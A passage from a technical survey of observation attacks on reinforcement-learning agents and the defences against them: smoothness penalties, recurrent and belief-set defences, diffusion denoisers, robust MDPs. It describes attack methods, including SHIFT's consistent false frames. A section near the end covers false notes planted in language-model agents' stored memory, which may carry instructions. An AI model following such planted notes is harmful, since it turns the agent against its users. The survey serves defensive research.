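| s₁ | 0 | −2 | 0 |
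| s₂ | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| s₃ | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The agent wants to play B in s₂ and avoid it elsewhere. If it opened with A, the attacker should report s₂ as s₃, so that the two possible states look the same. If it opened with B, the attacker should report s₂ truthfully and report s₁ as s₂. The best report in s₂ therefore depends on the agent's opening move. A memoryless attacker has to compromise, and can hold the agent to an average of 0.25 by reporting s₂ truthfully half the time. An attacker that remembers the opening can hold the agent to 0. It can't push the agent lower, because the agent can always get 0 by ignoring the reports and playing B.

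A designer who assumes that the attacker is memoryless might choose a plan that guarantees 0.25 against every such attacker. The agent tosses a coin to decide whether to open with A or B. After opening with A, it plays B if the report is s₂ and C otherwise. After opening with B, it plays B if the report is s₃ and A otherwise. But an attacker that remembers the opening can report s₂ as s₃ after A and report truthfully after B. The plan then averages −0.5, which is worse than the agent would have done by ignoring the reports.

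Kaplowitz and colleagues describe 0.25 as the value of the game when both sides are memoryless, but the plan above works only because the agent remembers its own opening. A strictly memoryless agent can guarantee no more than 0, because a memoryless attacker can do as much damage to it as an attacker with memory.

### Making the policy smooth

Since a best policy may not exist, Zhang and colleagues aim for a policy whose behaviour an attack cannot change much. If the agent acts in nearly the same way on every observation in B(s), the attacker's choice of observation has little effect on the agent's actions.

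They measure how far apart two action distributions are by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any set of actions. Let δ be the largest distance between π(· | s) and π(· | o) over all states s and all observations o in B(s). Then no attack can lower the value of any state by more than αδ, where

α = 2 [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] × max |R|

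With a discount of 0.99, γ/(1 − γ)² is 0.99/0.0001 = 9,900, so α is 19,802 times the largest reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy's total discounted reward is at most 100, so no attack can reduce it by more than 100. The bound is therefore informative only if 19,802 × δ is below 100, so δ must be below about 0.5%. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, δ must be about 0.05% or less. If the action is a single number with Gaussian noise, moving the average action by only about 1.3% of the noise's standard deviation produces a distance of 0.5%.

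The requirement is strict partly because the attacker gets a new chance at every step, and a discount of 0.99 corresponds to a run of 100 steps on average. It is also strict because the bound is loose. A different argument gives a better one. At each step, the attack changes the agent's action with probability at most δ. Until the first changed action, the attacked run is identical to a run without an attack. Counting all the reward after that point as lost gives, for rewards between 0 and 1,

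loss ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − δ)/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

With δ at 0.5%, this limits the loss to about 33, whereas the original bound gives 99.

This argument does not use the Markov property. Two runs with the same history so far have the same probabilities for what happens next, however much the environment depends on the past. Smoothness therefore still limits the damage in a non-Markovian environment, as long as the policy uses only the current observation. If the policy has memory, a false observation can stay there and affect many later actions. δ then has to cover every false history the attacker could have created, which is a much harder condition to meet.

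A smooth policy can also perform poorly, because the bound compares the policy's reward under attack with its reward without an attack. The coin-tossing robot has a δ of 0 and loses nothing to the attacker, but it earns only half of the available reward even without one.

### Training a smooth policy

To turn this into a training method, Zhang and colleagues add a penalty to standard algorithms. Their main example is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a popular algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. In their version, SA-PPO, the policy draws its action from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ(s) and covariance matrix C, and the penalty is

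½ Σₛ max over o in B(s) of (μ(o) − μ(s))ᵀ C⁻¹ (μ(o) − μ(s))

For each state, the algorithm looks for the false observation that would move the average action furthest, relative to the policy's noise. It then adjusts the policy to reduce that movement. Each term, including the ½, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action distributions under the true and false observations, a standard measure of difference that also bounds their total variation distance.

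Finding the worst observation is the hard part. Ordinary gradient methods cannot start from the true observation, because the gradient there is zero. One version of SA-PPO adds random noise to the search, and the other uses a convex relaxation of the neural network to compute an upper limit on how far any observation in B(s) could move the action.

The theorem requires a limit on every state, but the penalty sums terms only for the states the agent visited in training. A low penalty therefore does not extend the theorem's guarantee to unvisited states, and only experiments can show how well the method works.

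Zhang and colleagues tested it on simulated walking and hopping robots. The attacker could change each normalised measurement by up to 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.075 for the other two. The table shows average rewards for the version with the noisy search. "Attacked" means under the most damaging of five attacks.

| Robot | PPO | PPO, attacked | SA-PPO | SA-PPO, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
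| Walker2d | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

SA-PPO did better under attack on all three robots, and its reward was no lower when there was no attack. The benefit varied widely, though, with attacks reducing reward by only 8% on the humanoid but by 60% on the hopper. Training on attacked observations without the smoothness penalty did far worse, with a reward of 174 or less on the hopper even without an attack.

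All five attacks were memoryless, which doesn't weaken the test because the agents were memoryless too. A more serious limitation is that none of the attacks is guaranteed to find the worst false observations, so the true worst case could be lower than the table shows.

### Even memory gives no policy that is best from every start

Zhang and colleagues suggested policies with memory as one way to deal with the lack of a best policy. Kaplowitz and colleagues used the same three rooms to prove that memory does not solve the problem in general.

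A policy that is best from every room would have to earn 100 from rooms 2 and 3, as always staying does, and at least 50 from room 1, as coin tossing does. Suppose a robot with such a policy starts in room 1 and the attacker tells the truth. To earn anything, the robot must at some point have a chance of moving on. Before then, it has always stayed and always seen "room 1". Now suppose it starts in room 3 and the attacker always shows "room 1". The robot has the same history of observations and actions, so at the same point it has the same chance of moving on. Moving on would give up a reward, so this chance brings its average return from room 3 below the required 100.

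The proof assumes that the policy uses observations and past actions but not rewards. If the robot could also see its true rewards, it could find out whether it was in room 1 by staying once, because staying there earns 0. It could stay once, move on if it had earned nothing, and then stay forever. This policy would earn 100 when starting in room 2 or 3, and 99 when starting in room 1. No policy would be best from every room even then, because a robot that knew it was starting in room 1 could earn 100, but the conflict would shrink to a reward difference of 1. A signal that the attacker cannot alter is therefore very useful to an agent with memory. Deployed agents often have no reward signal, so they would need another trusted sensor.

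The conflict disappears once the designer specifies the probability of starting in each state, because this leaves only one average to maximise. For any starting distribution, Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing its own strategy. The agent's strategies in these equilibria are exactly the ones with the best worst-case return.

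### Computing a defence that uses memory

Kaplowitz and colleagues describe their algorithm as the first to approximate these equilibria. They convert the SA-MDP into a one-sided partially observable stochastic game, in which one player sees everything and the other sees only part. Horák and colleagues had already developed a solver for such games in 2023.

That solver expects both players to move at the same time, but in an SA-MDP the attacker moves first. The conversion therefore splits each step into two halves. In the first half, the attacker chooses the observation and the agent has only a dummy action. In the second half, the agent acts and the attacker has only a dummy action. The game now has twice as many steps, so the discount becomes √γ. Rewards arrive in the second halves, and dividing them by √γ keeps the return the same:

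(√γ)²ᵗ⁺¹ × R/√γ = γᵗR

The solver works with the agent's belief about the true state. The attacker's strategy replaces the observation function in the belief update, so the solver must also find that strategy. The solver keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of each belief, and tightens them by repeatedly exploring the branches of the game where the gap between them matters most. It stops when the gap at the starting belief is at most a chosen ε. It then returns a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by switching.

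The guarantee is strong, but computing the strategies quickly becomes expensive. These are the running times for randomly generated games with four actions:

| Steps | States | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 743 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 12,263 | 1.48 |
| 8 | 196,583 | 52 |
| 10 | 3.1 million | 2,200 |

The ten-step game ran on a single laptop processor core and needed up to 8.6 GB of memory. Every two extra steps multiplied the running time by roughly 20 to 40. If the time kept growing 30-fold with every two steps, a 20-step game would take about 1,700 years.

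Games with more structure can be much easier to solve. Kaplowitz and colleagues also solved 12 steps of the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, in 2.07 seconds. Each step lasted 30 frames, for a total of 360. The solver was fast because many game states lead to the same behaviour, and merging them left a small problem.

At first there was nothing to defend. With the default settings, the agent could play those 12 steps perfectly with a fixed sequence of actions, without looking at the screen, so false observations had no effect. Kaplowitz and colleagues therefore searched for two starting screens similar enough for the attacker to pass one off as the other, and gave each a probability of one half. The agent's values were then:

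- 0.857 with no attacker;
- 0.759 with an attacker and no memory on either side, which is an approximate figure;
- 0.817 with an attacker and memory on both sides.

In Freeway, giving both sides memory recovered about 59% of the loss, but in the two-step game above it lowered the agent's value. Kaplowitz and colleagues say that in theory memory on both sides can either help or hurt the agent, so the Freeway result is not evidence that it usually helps. That result also comes from one short game with a pair of starting screens chosen to be easy to confuse.

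The blind solution makes Freeway a questionable benchmark for robustness. Zhang and colleagues report that their smooth version of deep Q-learning kept a score of 30 under attack, while the ordinary version fell from 34 to 0. Some of that robustness may come from how little an agent needs to see to play the game.

### Why not settle for a memoryless defence?

McMahan and colleagues show that restricting the search to memoryless policies doesn't make a defence easy to find. When the attacker can falsify observations, the problem is NP-hard, even if both sides are memoryless and an approximately optimal policy is good enough. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Even with a single fixed attack, the agent faces a POMDP, and finding a nearly optimal memoryless policy for a POMDP is already NP-hard.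 Particular cases may still be easy, as Freeway was.

McMahan and colleagues give polynomial-time methods for finding memoryless defences, but only for environments where the agent sees the true state and the attacker cannot falsify that observation. The attacker may still interfere with the true state, the actions or the rewards. When the number of steps is fixed, the method works backwards from the last step. In each state, it computes the attacker's best response to each action the agent could take, then picks the action with the best result for the agent. The agent has no reason to randomise, because the attacker sees the chosen action before responding.

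They demonstrate the approach on a 10 × 10 grid with pools of lava, where the best undefended route earns a return of 3. The attacker can act only in two unmonitored regions, at the top right and bottom left. It reduces the return to −100 by falsifying the robot's position and to −160 by changing its actions. The defended robot takes a route between the two regions and still earns 3. This is a favourable case, since the robot can avoid the attacker without lowering its return.

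As in an ordinary MDP, the best memoryless defence does as well as any defence with memory if observations are reliable and the attacker only wants to do harm. It can do much worse if the attacker can falsify observations. In the three rooms, it earns at most about 61 from room 1, instead of the 100 possible with memory. The polynomial-time methods would do worse still, because they assume that observations are reliable. In the three rooms, with no other kind of attack to plan for, they would return the ordinary best policy, which earns 0 once the attacker lies about the room.

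## Does memory protect the agent or give the attacker another target?

In the three-room example, memory raised the robot's guaranteed return from about 61 to 100. But the exact methods for finding policies that use memory in this way work only on small problems. For larger ones, researchers usually train a recurrent neural network and hope it learns what to remember. This carries a risk, because a memory that helps an agent recognise false observations can also store them.

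### Training a recurrent policy against a learned attacker

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran early experiments on this question in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. They began with a small grid containing a target worth +1 and traps worth −1. The attacker could make the agent's position look like any of the four neighbouring cells. The best ordinary policy reached the target without interference but repeatedly walked into a trap under attack.

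An agent facing one fixed attacker is solving a POMDP, so the team used a standard POMDP solver. It produced a controller with eight memory states. Each observation moves the controller from one memory state to another, and the memory state determines the action. This controller earned close to the perfect reward under the same attack. Because the attacker could not adapt to the controller, the result shows only that memory can defeat an attack known in advance.

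For larger tasks, the team developed ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), which works as follows:

1. Keep the attacker fixed, run the agent on the false observations and improve the agent with PPO.
2. Keep the agent fixed and train the attacker to lower the agent's reward.
3. Repeat both steps until training ends.

The agent was either a network that uses only the current observation or a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common type of recurrent network. The LSTM learned from sequences of up to 100 steps. The table shows the average reward of four simulated robots under the most damaging of six types of attack. For each method, the team trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness. "Smoothness" is the SA-PPO penalty from the group's earlier work.

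| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |
| PPO, LSTM | 784 | 1,259 | −513 | −886 |
| SA-PPO (smoothness, no memory) | 1,076 | 2,908 | 2,511 | 3,028 |
| ATLA, no memory | 976 | 2,213 | 33 | 2,170 |
| ATLA, LSTM | 1,224 | 3,219 | 716 | 2,485 |
| ATLA, LSTM and smoothness | 1,772 | 3,239 | 3,765 | 4,806 |

Memory alone did little. Replacing the ordinary network with an LSTM in plain PPO added between 148 and 359 on three robots and lowered the reward on the fourth. This is what one would expect, because the true observations in these tasks contain nearly everything the agent needs. Without an attacker in training, the network has little reason to use its memory. With a learned attacker in training, the LSTM added more, from 248 on Hopper to 1,006 on Walker2d. (The HalfCheetah gain of 315 is small compared with the spread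 between runs.)

On Ant, a four-legged robot, the reward rose by 4,637 from the first row to the last. Memory contributed 359 of this, the learned attacker 1,229 and smoothness 3,049, or about two thirds. The split depends on the order in which the parts are added, but smoothness alone already reached a reward of 2,511. The table has no memoryless agent trained with both a learned attacker and smoothness, so it does not show how much memory contributes to the best result. On Walker2d, by contrast, adding smoothness to the ATLA LSTM made almost no difference.

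Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing two weaknesses. A neural network's output can change sharply after a tiny change in its input, and smoothness reduces that. A policy can also be wrong because two different situations look alike, and memory helps with that. Ant has 111 measurements, compared with 11 for Hopper and 17 for the other two, which gives an attacker many more ways to exploit the network's sensitivity.

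The full combination also reduced reward less than SA-PPO did when there was no attack. On HalfCheetah, plain PPO earned 7,117, SA-PPO 3,632 and the full combination 6,157.

These figures may overstate how robust the LSTM agents are. The best attack on an agent with memory can depend on what that memory contains, so a learned attacker that observes only the true state may not find it.

### Keeping a set of possible states

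An LSTM has to learn how to use past observations. A defence can instead keep an explicit estimate of the true state, but a standard belief update will not work because the attacker's rule is unknown.

Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, avoid the problem by dropping the probabilities. Their "belief" is a set M of states that the agent could be in. If the attacker can change an observation by at most ε, the agent proceeds as follows:

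1. Start with all states within ε of the first observation.
2. After each action, replace M with all the states that the action could lead to from a state in M.
3. When the next observation arrives, remove every state that is more than ε away from it.
4. Choose the action with the best worst case, which is the action a that maximises the minimum of Q(m, a) over all m in M.

The true state stays in M as long as the attacker respects the limit and the agent knows which transitions are possible. Step 2 relies on the Markov property. If a hidden variable such as a strong wind can push a robot further than the model allows, the true state can fall outside M.

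Suppose a robot moves one cell east at each step and an attacker can shift its position reading by up to two cells. The robot starts in cell 10 and receives the correct reading, so M contains cells 8 to 12. The robot moves to cell 11, and the attacker shows 13. Cells 9 to 13 were possible after the move, but only 11, 12 and 13 are within two cells of the reading. The robot then moves to cell 12, and the attacker shows 10. The candidates after this move are 12, 13 and 14, and only 12, the robot's true position, is within two cells of the reading.

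The attacker's mistake was to change the error. If every reading from the start is two cells too high, the robot sees 12, 13 and 14, and M is 10 to 14, then 11 to 15, then 12 to 16. M never shrinks, so the robot learns nothing from the history that it could not learn from the latest reading alone. Memory helps against false observations that contradict each other, but an attacker can choose false observations that are consistent.

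During training, Sun and Zheng simulate an attacker that looks for the false observation with the lowest Q-value, given how the agent will respond. The Q-function takes true states as input, but the agent chooses its actions from the false observations and M, as it must after training.

In large or continuous environments, where exact sets of possible states are impractical, the method uses a recurrent network with a built-in particle filter to produce several guesses at the true state. The network learns from runs in which both the agent and the attacker act at random. Its guesses may not include the true state, especially when a real attacker does not act at random.

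In a continuous grid with gold to find and a bomb to avoid, this version, BP-DQN, averaged 163 without an attack. When the attacker had a large budget, it averaged 176 against a gradient-based attack and 177 against a learned attacker. Ordinary deep Q-learning averaged 156.5 without an attack, but −53 and −36 under the same two attacks, and a smoothness-based defence scored −100 and −68 under them. Smoothness works badly here because most false observations look like real positions that call for different actions, so a good policy cannot treat them all alike. BP-DQN's lead was much less clear against a third attack, where it scored 114 and ordinary deep Q-learning scored 98, with large variation between runs.

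Sun and Zheng then removed one part of the defence at a time. Worst-case planning without the history scored −71, a single guess at the true state without worst-case planning scored 45.7, and the full method scored 176. The first two scores come from changes made at test time without retraining, so they may understate what each part could do alone. They still suggest that a worst-case planner needs a way to narrow down the possible states, because otherwise its worst case covers too many of them.

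The theory only weakly limits how much reward an agent can lose by being pessimistic. For a version without history, the loss compared with the best policy in an attack-free environment is eventually at most Δ(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)², where Δ grows with the attack budget and with how sharply rewards and transitions change between neighbouring states. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, Δ is multiplied by 19,900, almost the same as in the bound for smooth policies. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only when Δ is below about 0.005.

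### Weighing the attacker's likely choices

Planning for the worst state in a set can be too cautious, because an attacker would have no reason to show some observations in some states. In *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) use this idea to assign probabilities to the possible states. Their adversarial counterfactual error is the value the agent would have if its observation were true, minus its value given its belief about the real state. They train the agent to earn a high reward while keeping this error small.

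The exact error needs a model of the environment and a belief based on the full history. Their practical version uses only the current observation o:

δ(o) = R(o, a) − Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ E[δ(o′)]

The first two terms give the difference between the apparent reward and the expected real one, and the last adds the discounted future error. In the better of their two methods, called A3B, training works as follows:

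1. Sample states within ε of the observation. The experiments used ten.
2. For each sampled state s, search for the false observation that would change the agent's action probabilities most if s were true.
3. Give s a score z(s), which is the change caused by the actual observation divided by the largest change found. Both are Kullback–Leibler divergences.
4. Set each b(s) in proportion to e to the power z(s), so that the probabilities add up to 1.
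5. Calculate the error, multiply it by 0.2 and subtract it from PPO's usual estimate of how good each action was.

A low score means that an attacker in state s could have shown the agent a much more damaging observation, so s is less likely to be the true state. The resulting belief rarely favours one state strongly. If the search in step 2 finds the worst observation, every score lies between 0 and 1, so no state gets more than about 2.7 times the probability of another.

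The table shows rewards against PA-AD, an attack that uses reinforcement learning to plan over many steps. Protected, an earlier defence by Liu and colleagues, prepares several policies that use a history of observations. It learns from complete runs which policies work best against the current attacker.

| Defence | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −388 | 427 | 167 | −121 |
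| A3B | 4,478 | 4,931 | 2,580 | 3,205 |
| Protected, no adaptation | 2,331 | 4,480 | 2,210 | 3,103 |
| Protected, with adaptation | 4,411 | 5,803 | 2,896 | 4,312 |

A3B did better than Protected on all four robots when Protected could not adapt, but worse on three of them when Protected could. Belaire and colleagues object that adaptation can take hundreds of runs, which is no use to a self-driving car that crashes on its first run. The objection is sound for such systems, but a warehouse robot that can fail safely might benefit from adapting.

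A3B performs well without memory, and adding memory barely helped. A version with an LSTM and a two-step belief raised HalfCheetah's reward from 4,986 to 5,002 under one attack and from 5,110 to 5,171 under another. On Hopper, the reward rose by 41 under the first attack and fell by 12 under the second. One likely reason is that states within ε of each other usually need similar actions in these tasks, so it matters less which one is the true state. The number of combinations to consider also grows exponentially with the length of the history.

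Protected seems to depend more on its history. Even compared with the version that does not adapt, limiting it to one observation reduced its reward under attack from 4,551 to 2,241 on HalfCheetah, but only from 2,398 to 2,198 on Hopper. The Ant figures in that comparison match HalfCheetah figures elsewhere in the paper, including the standard deviations, which suggests a copying error. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how much history matters.

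### Denoisers and false histories

Another way to use memory is to clean up each observation before the policy receives it. The usual tool is a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove noise from data step by step. It has learned what normal observations look like, so it can often restore a corrupted one to something close to the original.

The diffusion model-based predictor, or DMBP, uses earlier observations as well as the current one. It removes the perturbation from each new observation and passes the result to an existing policy, which needs no retraining. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) describes DMBP as robust to random noise and two kinds of deliberate attack, but reports that it relies on true observations at the start of a run and that the number of denoising steps must be set by hand for each type and strength of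 noise. To handle observations with a constant offset, the paper first estimates the offset with a separate forecasting model and subtracts it, then applies DMBP. A constant offset is the same kind of consistent error that the robot's set M could not detect.

Sun and Zheng developed DP-DQN, a defence that denoises images. It adds a little noise to the current frame, uses a diffusion model to produce several cleaned versions, and chooses the action whose worst outcome across them is best. In Pong, where the maximum score is 21, it scored 19.3 against a strong learned attacker that reduced ordinary deep Q-learning to −21. It still scored 18.8 without worst-case planning, so the denoiser accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

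These results depend on the type of attack. Earlier attacks changed each pixel slightly, which rarely alters what a picture shows. A pedestrian under noise is still in the same place, and a denoiser can remove the noise. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model for the attack itself. The attack, SHIFT, generates realistic frames with different content, such as a crossing without the pedestrian, and is guided towards content that leads the agent to a bad action.

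SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O generates false frames that fit the true history, so they stay close to reality. SHIFT-I generates frames that fit what the agent has already seen, including earlier false frames, so the agent sees an imaginary run that is consistent from one frame to the next. The table shows average rewards over ten runs with an attack at every step, with SHIFT-O first in each pair and SHIFT-I second.

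| Environment | No attack | No defence | DP-DQN | DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 / −21.0 | −20.6 / −21.0 | −14.0 / −20.6 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 1.2 / 12.2 | 21.8 / 10.6 | 22.0 / 19.2 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −354 / −318 | −116 / −303 | −185 / −302 |
| AirSim (driving) | 40.3 | 9.8 / 6.2 | 18.8 / 4.8 | 20.8 / 6.2 |

Against SHIFT-O, both denoisers did better than no defence in all four environments, though DP-DQN did only slightly better in Pong. Against SHIFT-I, most of that advantage disappeared. In the driving simulator, for example, DMBP earned 6.2, the same as the undefended agent. A denoiser that uses history can spot a frame that doesn't follow from the previous ones, but SHIFT-I's frames do follow from them. This explanation fits DMBP best, because the original DP-DQN cleaned each frame without looking at earlier ones. Sun and colleagues, though, class both as history-based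 and give both a history of four steps.

The Freeway scores are less impressive than they look. Sun and Zheng note that an agent that always moves forward, whatever is on the screen, scores around 21. With either denoiser, the agent scored about the same as that against SHIFT-O and lower against SHIFT-I.

SHIFT's attacker knows the policy and all its defences, sees the true state in real time and can practise in a clean copy of the environment. SHIFT-I's imaginary run can drift far from the real one, so Sun and colleagues point out that a single true observation can expose the attack if it arrives before the damage is done. Their main experiments do not include BP-DQN or A3B, so the results do not show how well an explicit set of possible states or A3B's weighted belief would resist SHIFT.

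### Should memory predict observations or earn reward?

The recurrent part of BP-DQN learns to predict the true state, while ATLA's LSTM learns whatever helps it earn reward. Kar and colleagues compared these two kinds of training in 2026, although without an attacker. Their algorithm, ASMPG, trains one network to update the agent's summary of the past and another to choose actions from that summary. Both learn from reward:

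∇J = E[ Σₜ Rₜ × ( ∇ log ν(Sₜ | Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Oₜ) + ∇ log φ(Aₜ | Sₜ) ) ]

J is the expected return, Rₜ is the total reward from step t to the end of the run, ν gives the probabilities of the next summary Sₜ, and φ gives the probabilities of the next action. After a good run, the algorithm makes the actions and memory updates that led to it more likely. The formula holds even if the environment depends on the entire past, because changing the networks does not change the environment's probabilities. The algorithm provably approaches a point where small changes to the networks no longer improve the return, but that point may not be the best solution.

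Kar and colleagues tested ASMPG on five tasks with hidden information, including repairing a machine whose wear the agent cannot see and balancing a pole while observing only velocities. They compared it with two methods that train a summary of the same size to predict future observations. When they compared the best policies found during training over ten repetitions, ASMPG had the highest median in all five tasks. Its learning curves fluctuated more in some tasks, because it relies on estimates based on the reward of whole runs, which are noisy.

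It is an open question whether a memory trained to predict observations is safer under attack than one trained for reward. A memory trained to predict observations stores many details that do not affect reward, which gives an attacker more inputs to manipulate. But it also produces a prediction that a defender can compare with the next observation, although SHIFT-I shows how an attacker can make observations fit the prediction. A memory trained for reward can leave out irrelevant details, so tampering with them should do less harm. However, whatever it keeps is likely to affect the agent's actions, and it produces no prediction for a defender to check.

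The training conditions probably matter at least as much as the objective. If all training observations are true, a memory trained for reward learns to rely on them, so swapping the cue works against the robot that remembers it. ATLA trains the memory under attack, so the LSTM can learn how far to rely on each observation. BP-DQN's recurrent network learns from random attacks before the policy starts training, so it cannot adjust to an attacker that targets it.

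### How long a false observation lasts

A false frame leaves a four-frame stack after four steps, but a recurrent network has no such limit. Consider the simplest possible recurrent memory, a single number h that the agent updates with each new input x:

hₜ₊₁ = λhₜ + xₜ

If a memory keeps a fraction λ of its contents at each step, an attacker who changes one input by e leaves an error of λᵏe after k more steps. With λ = 0.9, 35% of the error remains after 10 steps and 0.5% after 50. With λ = 0.99, 61% remains after 50 steps. An agent that has to remember a cue for 50 steps needs a λ close to 1, so it will remember a false cue for just as long. An LSTM can adjust how much it keeps at each step, so it could learn to discard a suspicious input, but only if training rewards doing so.

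An error can last even longer when the agent keeps an explicit set of possible states. For example, suppose the robot moves exactly one cell east at each step and its defence assumes that readings are wrong by at most two cells. It starts in cell 10 with a correct reading, so M contains cells 8 to 12. The robot then moves to cell 11, and the attacker exceeds the two-cell limit once by changing the reading to 15. After the move, the possible cells are 9 to 13, but only 13 is within two cells of the reading, so M now contains only cell 13 and excludes the robot's true position.

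All later readings are true, but the robot never recovers. When it is in cell 12, it estimates that it is in cell 14, which is within two cells of the true reading. Its estimates stay within two cells of the true readings at every later step. A memoryless robot would have been wrong only once. If the robot allowed for moves of zero, one or two cells, its set of possible positions would grow after every move. Assuming it still moved one cell at a time, its true position would be back in the set by the second true reading. Uncertainty about movement makes the set less precise but helps the robot recover from errors.

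This example breaks the assumption behind M, so it does not contradict the guarantee. It shows that a defence with memory can turn one brief violation into a lasting error. A simple precaution is to restart the estimate from time to time using a trusted sensor. Restarting from an ordinary reading would also remove old errors, but it would throw away the history that makes the defence useful.

The experiments above do not isolate the effect of one false observation on memory. ATLA's attackers can falsify every observation. SHIFT was also tested with attacks on a quarter of the steps, but SHIFT-I keeps showing false frames between attacks to maintain the imaginary run. SHIFT-O shows true frames between attacks, so it is the closest available test of recovery. In Doom, DMBP averaged 65 when SHIFT-O attacked a quarter of the steps, compared with −185 when it attacked every step and 75 for the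 undefended agent without an attack. In Pong, DMBP averaged −9.8 even with the less frequent attack.

Those scores combine errors in memory with real consequences, since a missed ball costs a point even if the agent immediately forgets the false frame. Measuring persistence properly would require giving two copies of the agent the same true observations, except for one false observation given to only one copy. The researcher could then count the steps until both copies choose the same actions again. Sun and Zheng say that building a strong attacker that manipulates the agent's belief is an open problem.

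### Stored memory in language-model agents

Some agents built on language models save notes or records of past tasks as text and retrieve them later. If an attacker gets a false record into that store, it could affect a decision weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has no part in. A recurrent policy's memory, by contrast, usually resets with each run.

The formal models in this section cover only part of this situation. In the chatbot example from Kar and colleagues, the agent state might record the user's intent and the people or things mentioned so far, and it could also hold retrieved notes. But the example has no attacker, and a false note is only analogous to a false observation in an SA-MDP. An SA-MDP requires a perturbation set for each state, and free text has no obvious equivalent of "within ε of the truth". A note can also contain an instruction, which the agent may follow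 instead of treating it as evidence about the world.

One advantage of text memory for a defender is that a system can record where each note came from, keep notes from untrusted sources separate and delete a false one once somebody finds it. A recurrent network mixes all its past inputs into the same set of numbers, so removing the effect of one observation generally means restoring a copy of the memory saved before the attack and replaying the other inputs received since.

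## Can a defence treat the worst case as chosen afresh at each step?

A defence can also prepare for the worst disturbance without trying to recognise it. Most such methods pick the worst disturbance separately at each step, which makes planning almost as easy as in an ordinary MDP. But real disturbances tend to last, so the planner also prepares for sequences of events that cannot happen, and may give up a lot of reward as a result.

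### Robust MDPs and rectangular sets

In a robust MDP, the designer knows only a set that contains the true transition probabilities. The aim is to find the policy with the highest worst-case return over that set. Researchers often picture an adversary who sees the agent's policy and then picks the member of the set that gives that policy the lowest return. The adversary can represent a real attacker, bad weather or errors in a simulator.

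The set is rectangular if the adversary can choose the transition probabilities of each state independently of the others. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes this condition as a product:

𝒫 = 𝒫₁ × 𝒫₂ × … × 𝒫ₙ

Here 𝒫ₛ contains the possible transition probabilities out of state s, and the adversary may combine its choices for different states in any way. Similarly, in a rectangle on a graph, any x within its width can go with any y within its height, whereas on a diagonal line, choosing x fixes y.

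This version is called s-rectangularity. A stronger version, sa-rectangularity, also lets the adversary choose independently for each action. Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with a shop that orders stock while an adversary controls demand. Under s-rectangularity, demand can depend on how much stock the shop already has, while under sa-rectangularity it can also depend on the latest order. The adversary can then make demand low after every large order and high after every small one, which is rarely realistic.

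With an s-rectangular set, a planner can use the robust Bellman equation:

u(s) = max over φ, min over p in 𝒫ₛ, of Σₐ φ(a) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | a) u(s′) ]

In each state, the agent chooses φ, its probabilities for the available actions, and the adversary responds with the worst transition probabilities p. Each state has its own minimum, so a planner can solve the equation by value iteration.

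### One wind blowing in two directions

Suppose a drone flies east to deliver a parcel and then flies home. It earns 1 for each leg it finishes on time, which requires a tailwind. On each leg, the wind blows from the west with probability p and from the east otherwise. The designer knows nothing about p except that it is the same for both legs.

The drone's average reward is p on the way out and 1 − p on the way back. These averages add up to 1 for every value of p, so the designer can count on that total.

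A rectangular set treats the two legs as separate states, each with its own probability. The total becomes p₁ + (1 − p₂), which is 0 in the worst case, when p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 1. The wind would then always blow from the east on the way out and from the west on the way back, even though both probabilities describe the same wind. If a van could make the delivery for a guaranteed reward of 0.6, a planner using the rectangular set would choose the van and give up 0.4.

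Grand-Clément gives an example with the same structure, in which one unknown parameter controls the transitions out of two states. The adversary wants the parameter to be 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. If the agent might start in either state, the adversary has to compromise on a single shared value, and the agent can take advantage of that.

The rectangular guarantee is still true. The rectangular set contains every possibility in the real set as well as some impossible ones, so for any policy

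worst return over the rectangular set ≤ worst return over the real set ≤ actual return

The second inequality requires the true transition probabilities to lie in the real set. Designers often estimate the set from data, so they cannot be sure of this. If the set has a 95% chance of containing the true probabilities, the policy has at least a 95% chance of achieving at least the return the planner computed.

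The guarantee can hold even without the Markov property. Wang and colleagues prove that the robust Bellman equation gives the right value even against an adversary who chooses each transition based on the entire history. The guarantee therefore covers a hidden variable that changes the probabilities from step to step, as long as the agent sees the model's state and the transition probabilities given the history stay within the uncertainty set.

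In the cue and door example, a planner that knows nothing about the cue could allow for any probability from 0 to 1 that pressing the button succeeds. It would decide not to press, and its guarantee of 0 would be correct. But a robot that remembers the cue earns 0.5, so leaving the cue out of the planner's model lowers the reward even though the guarantee still holds.

### An agent that learns can beat the equation

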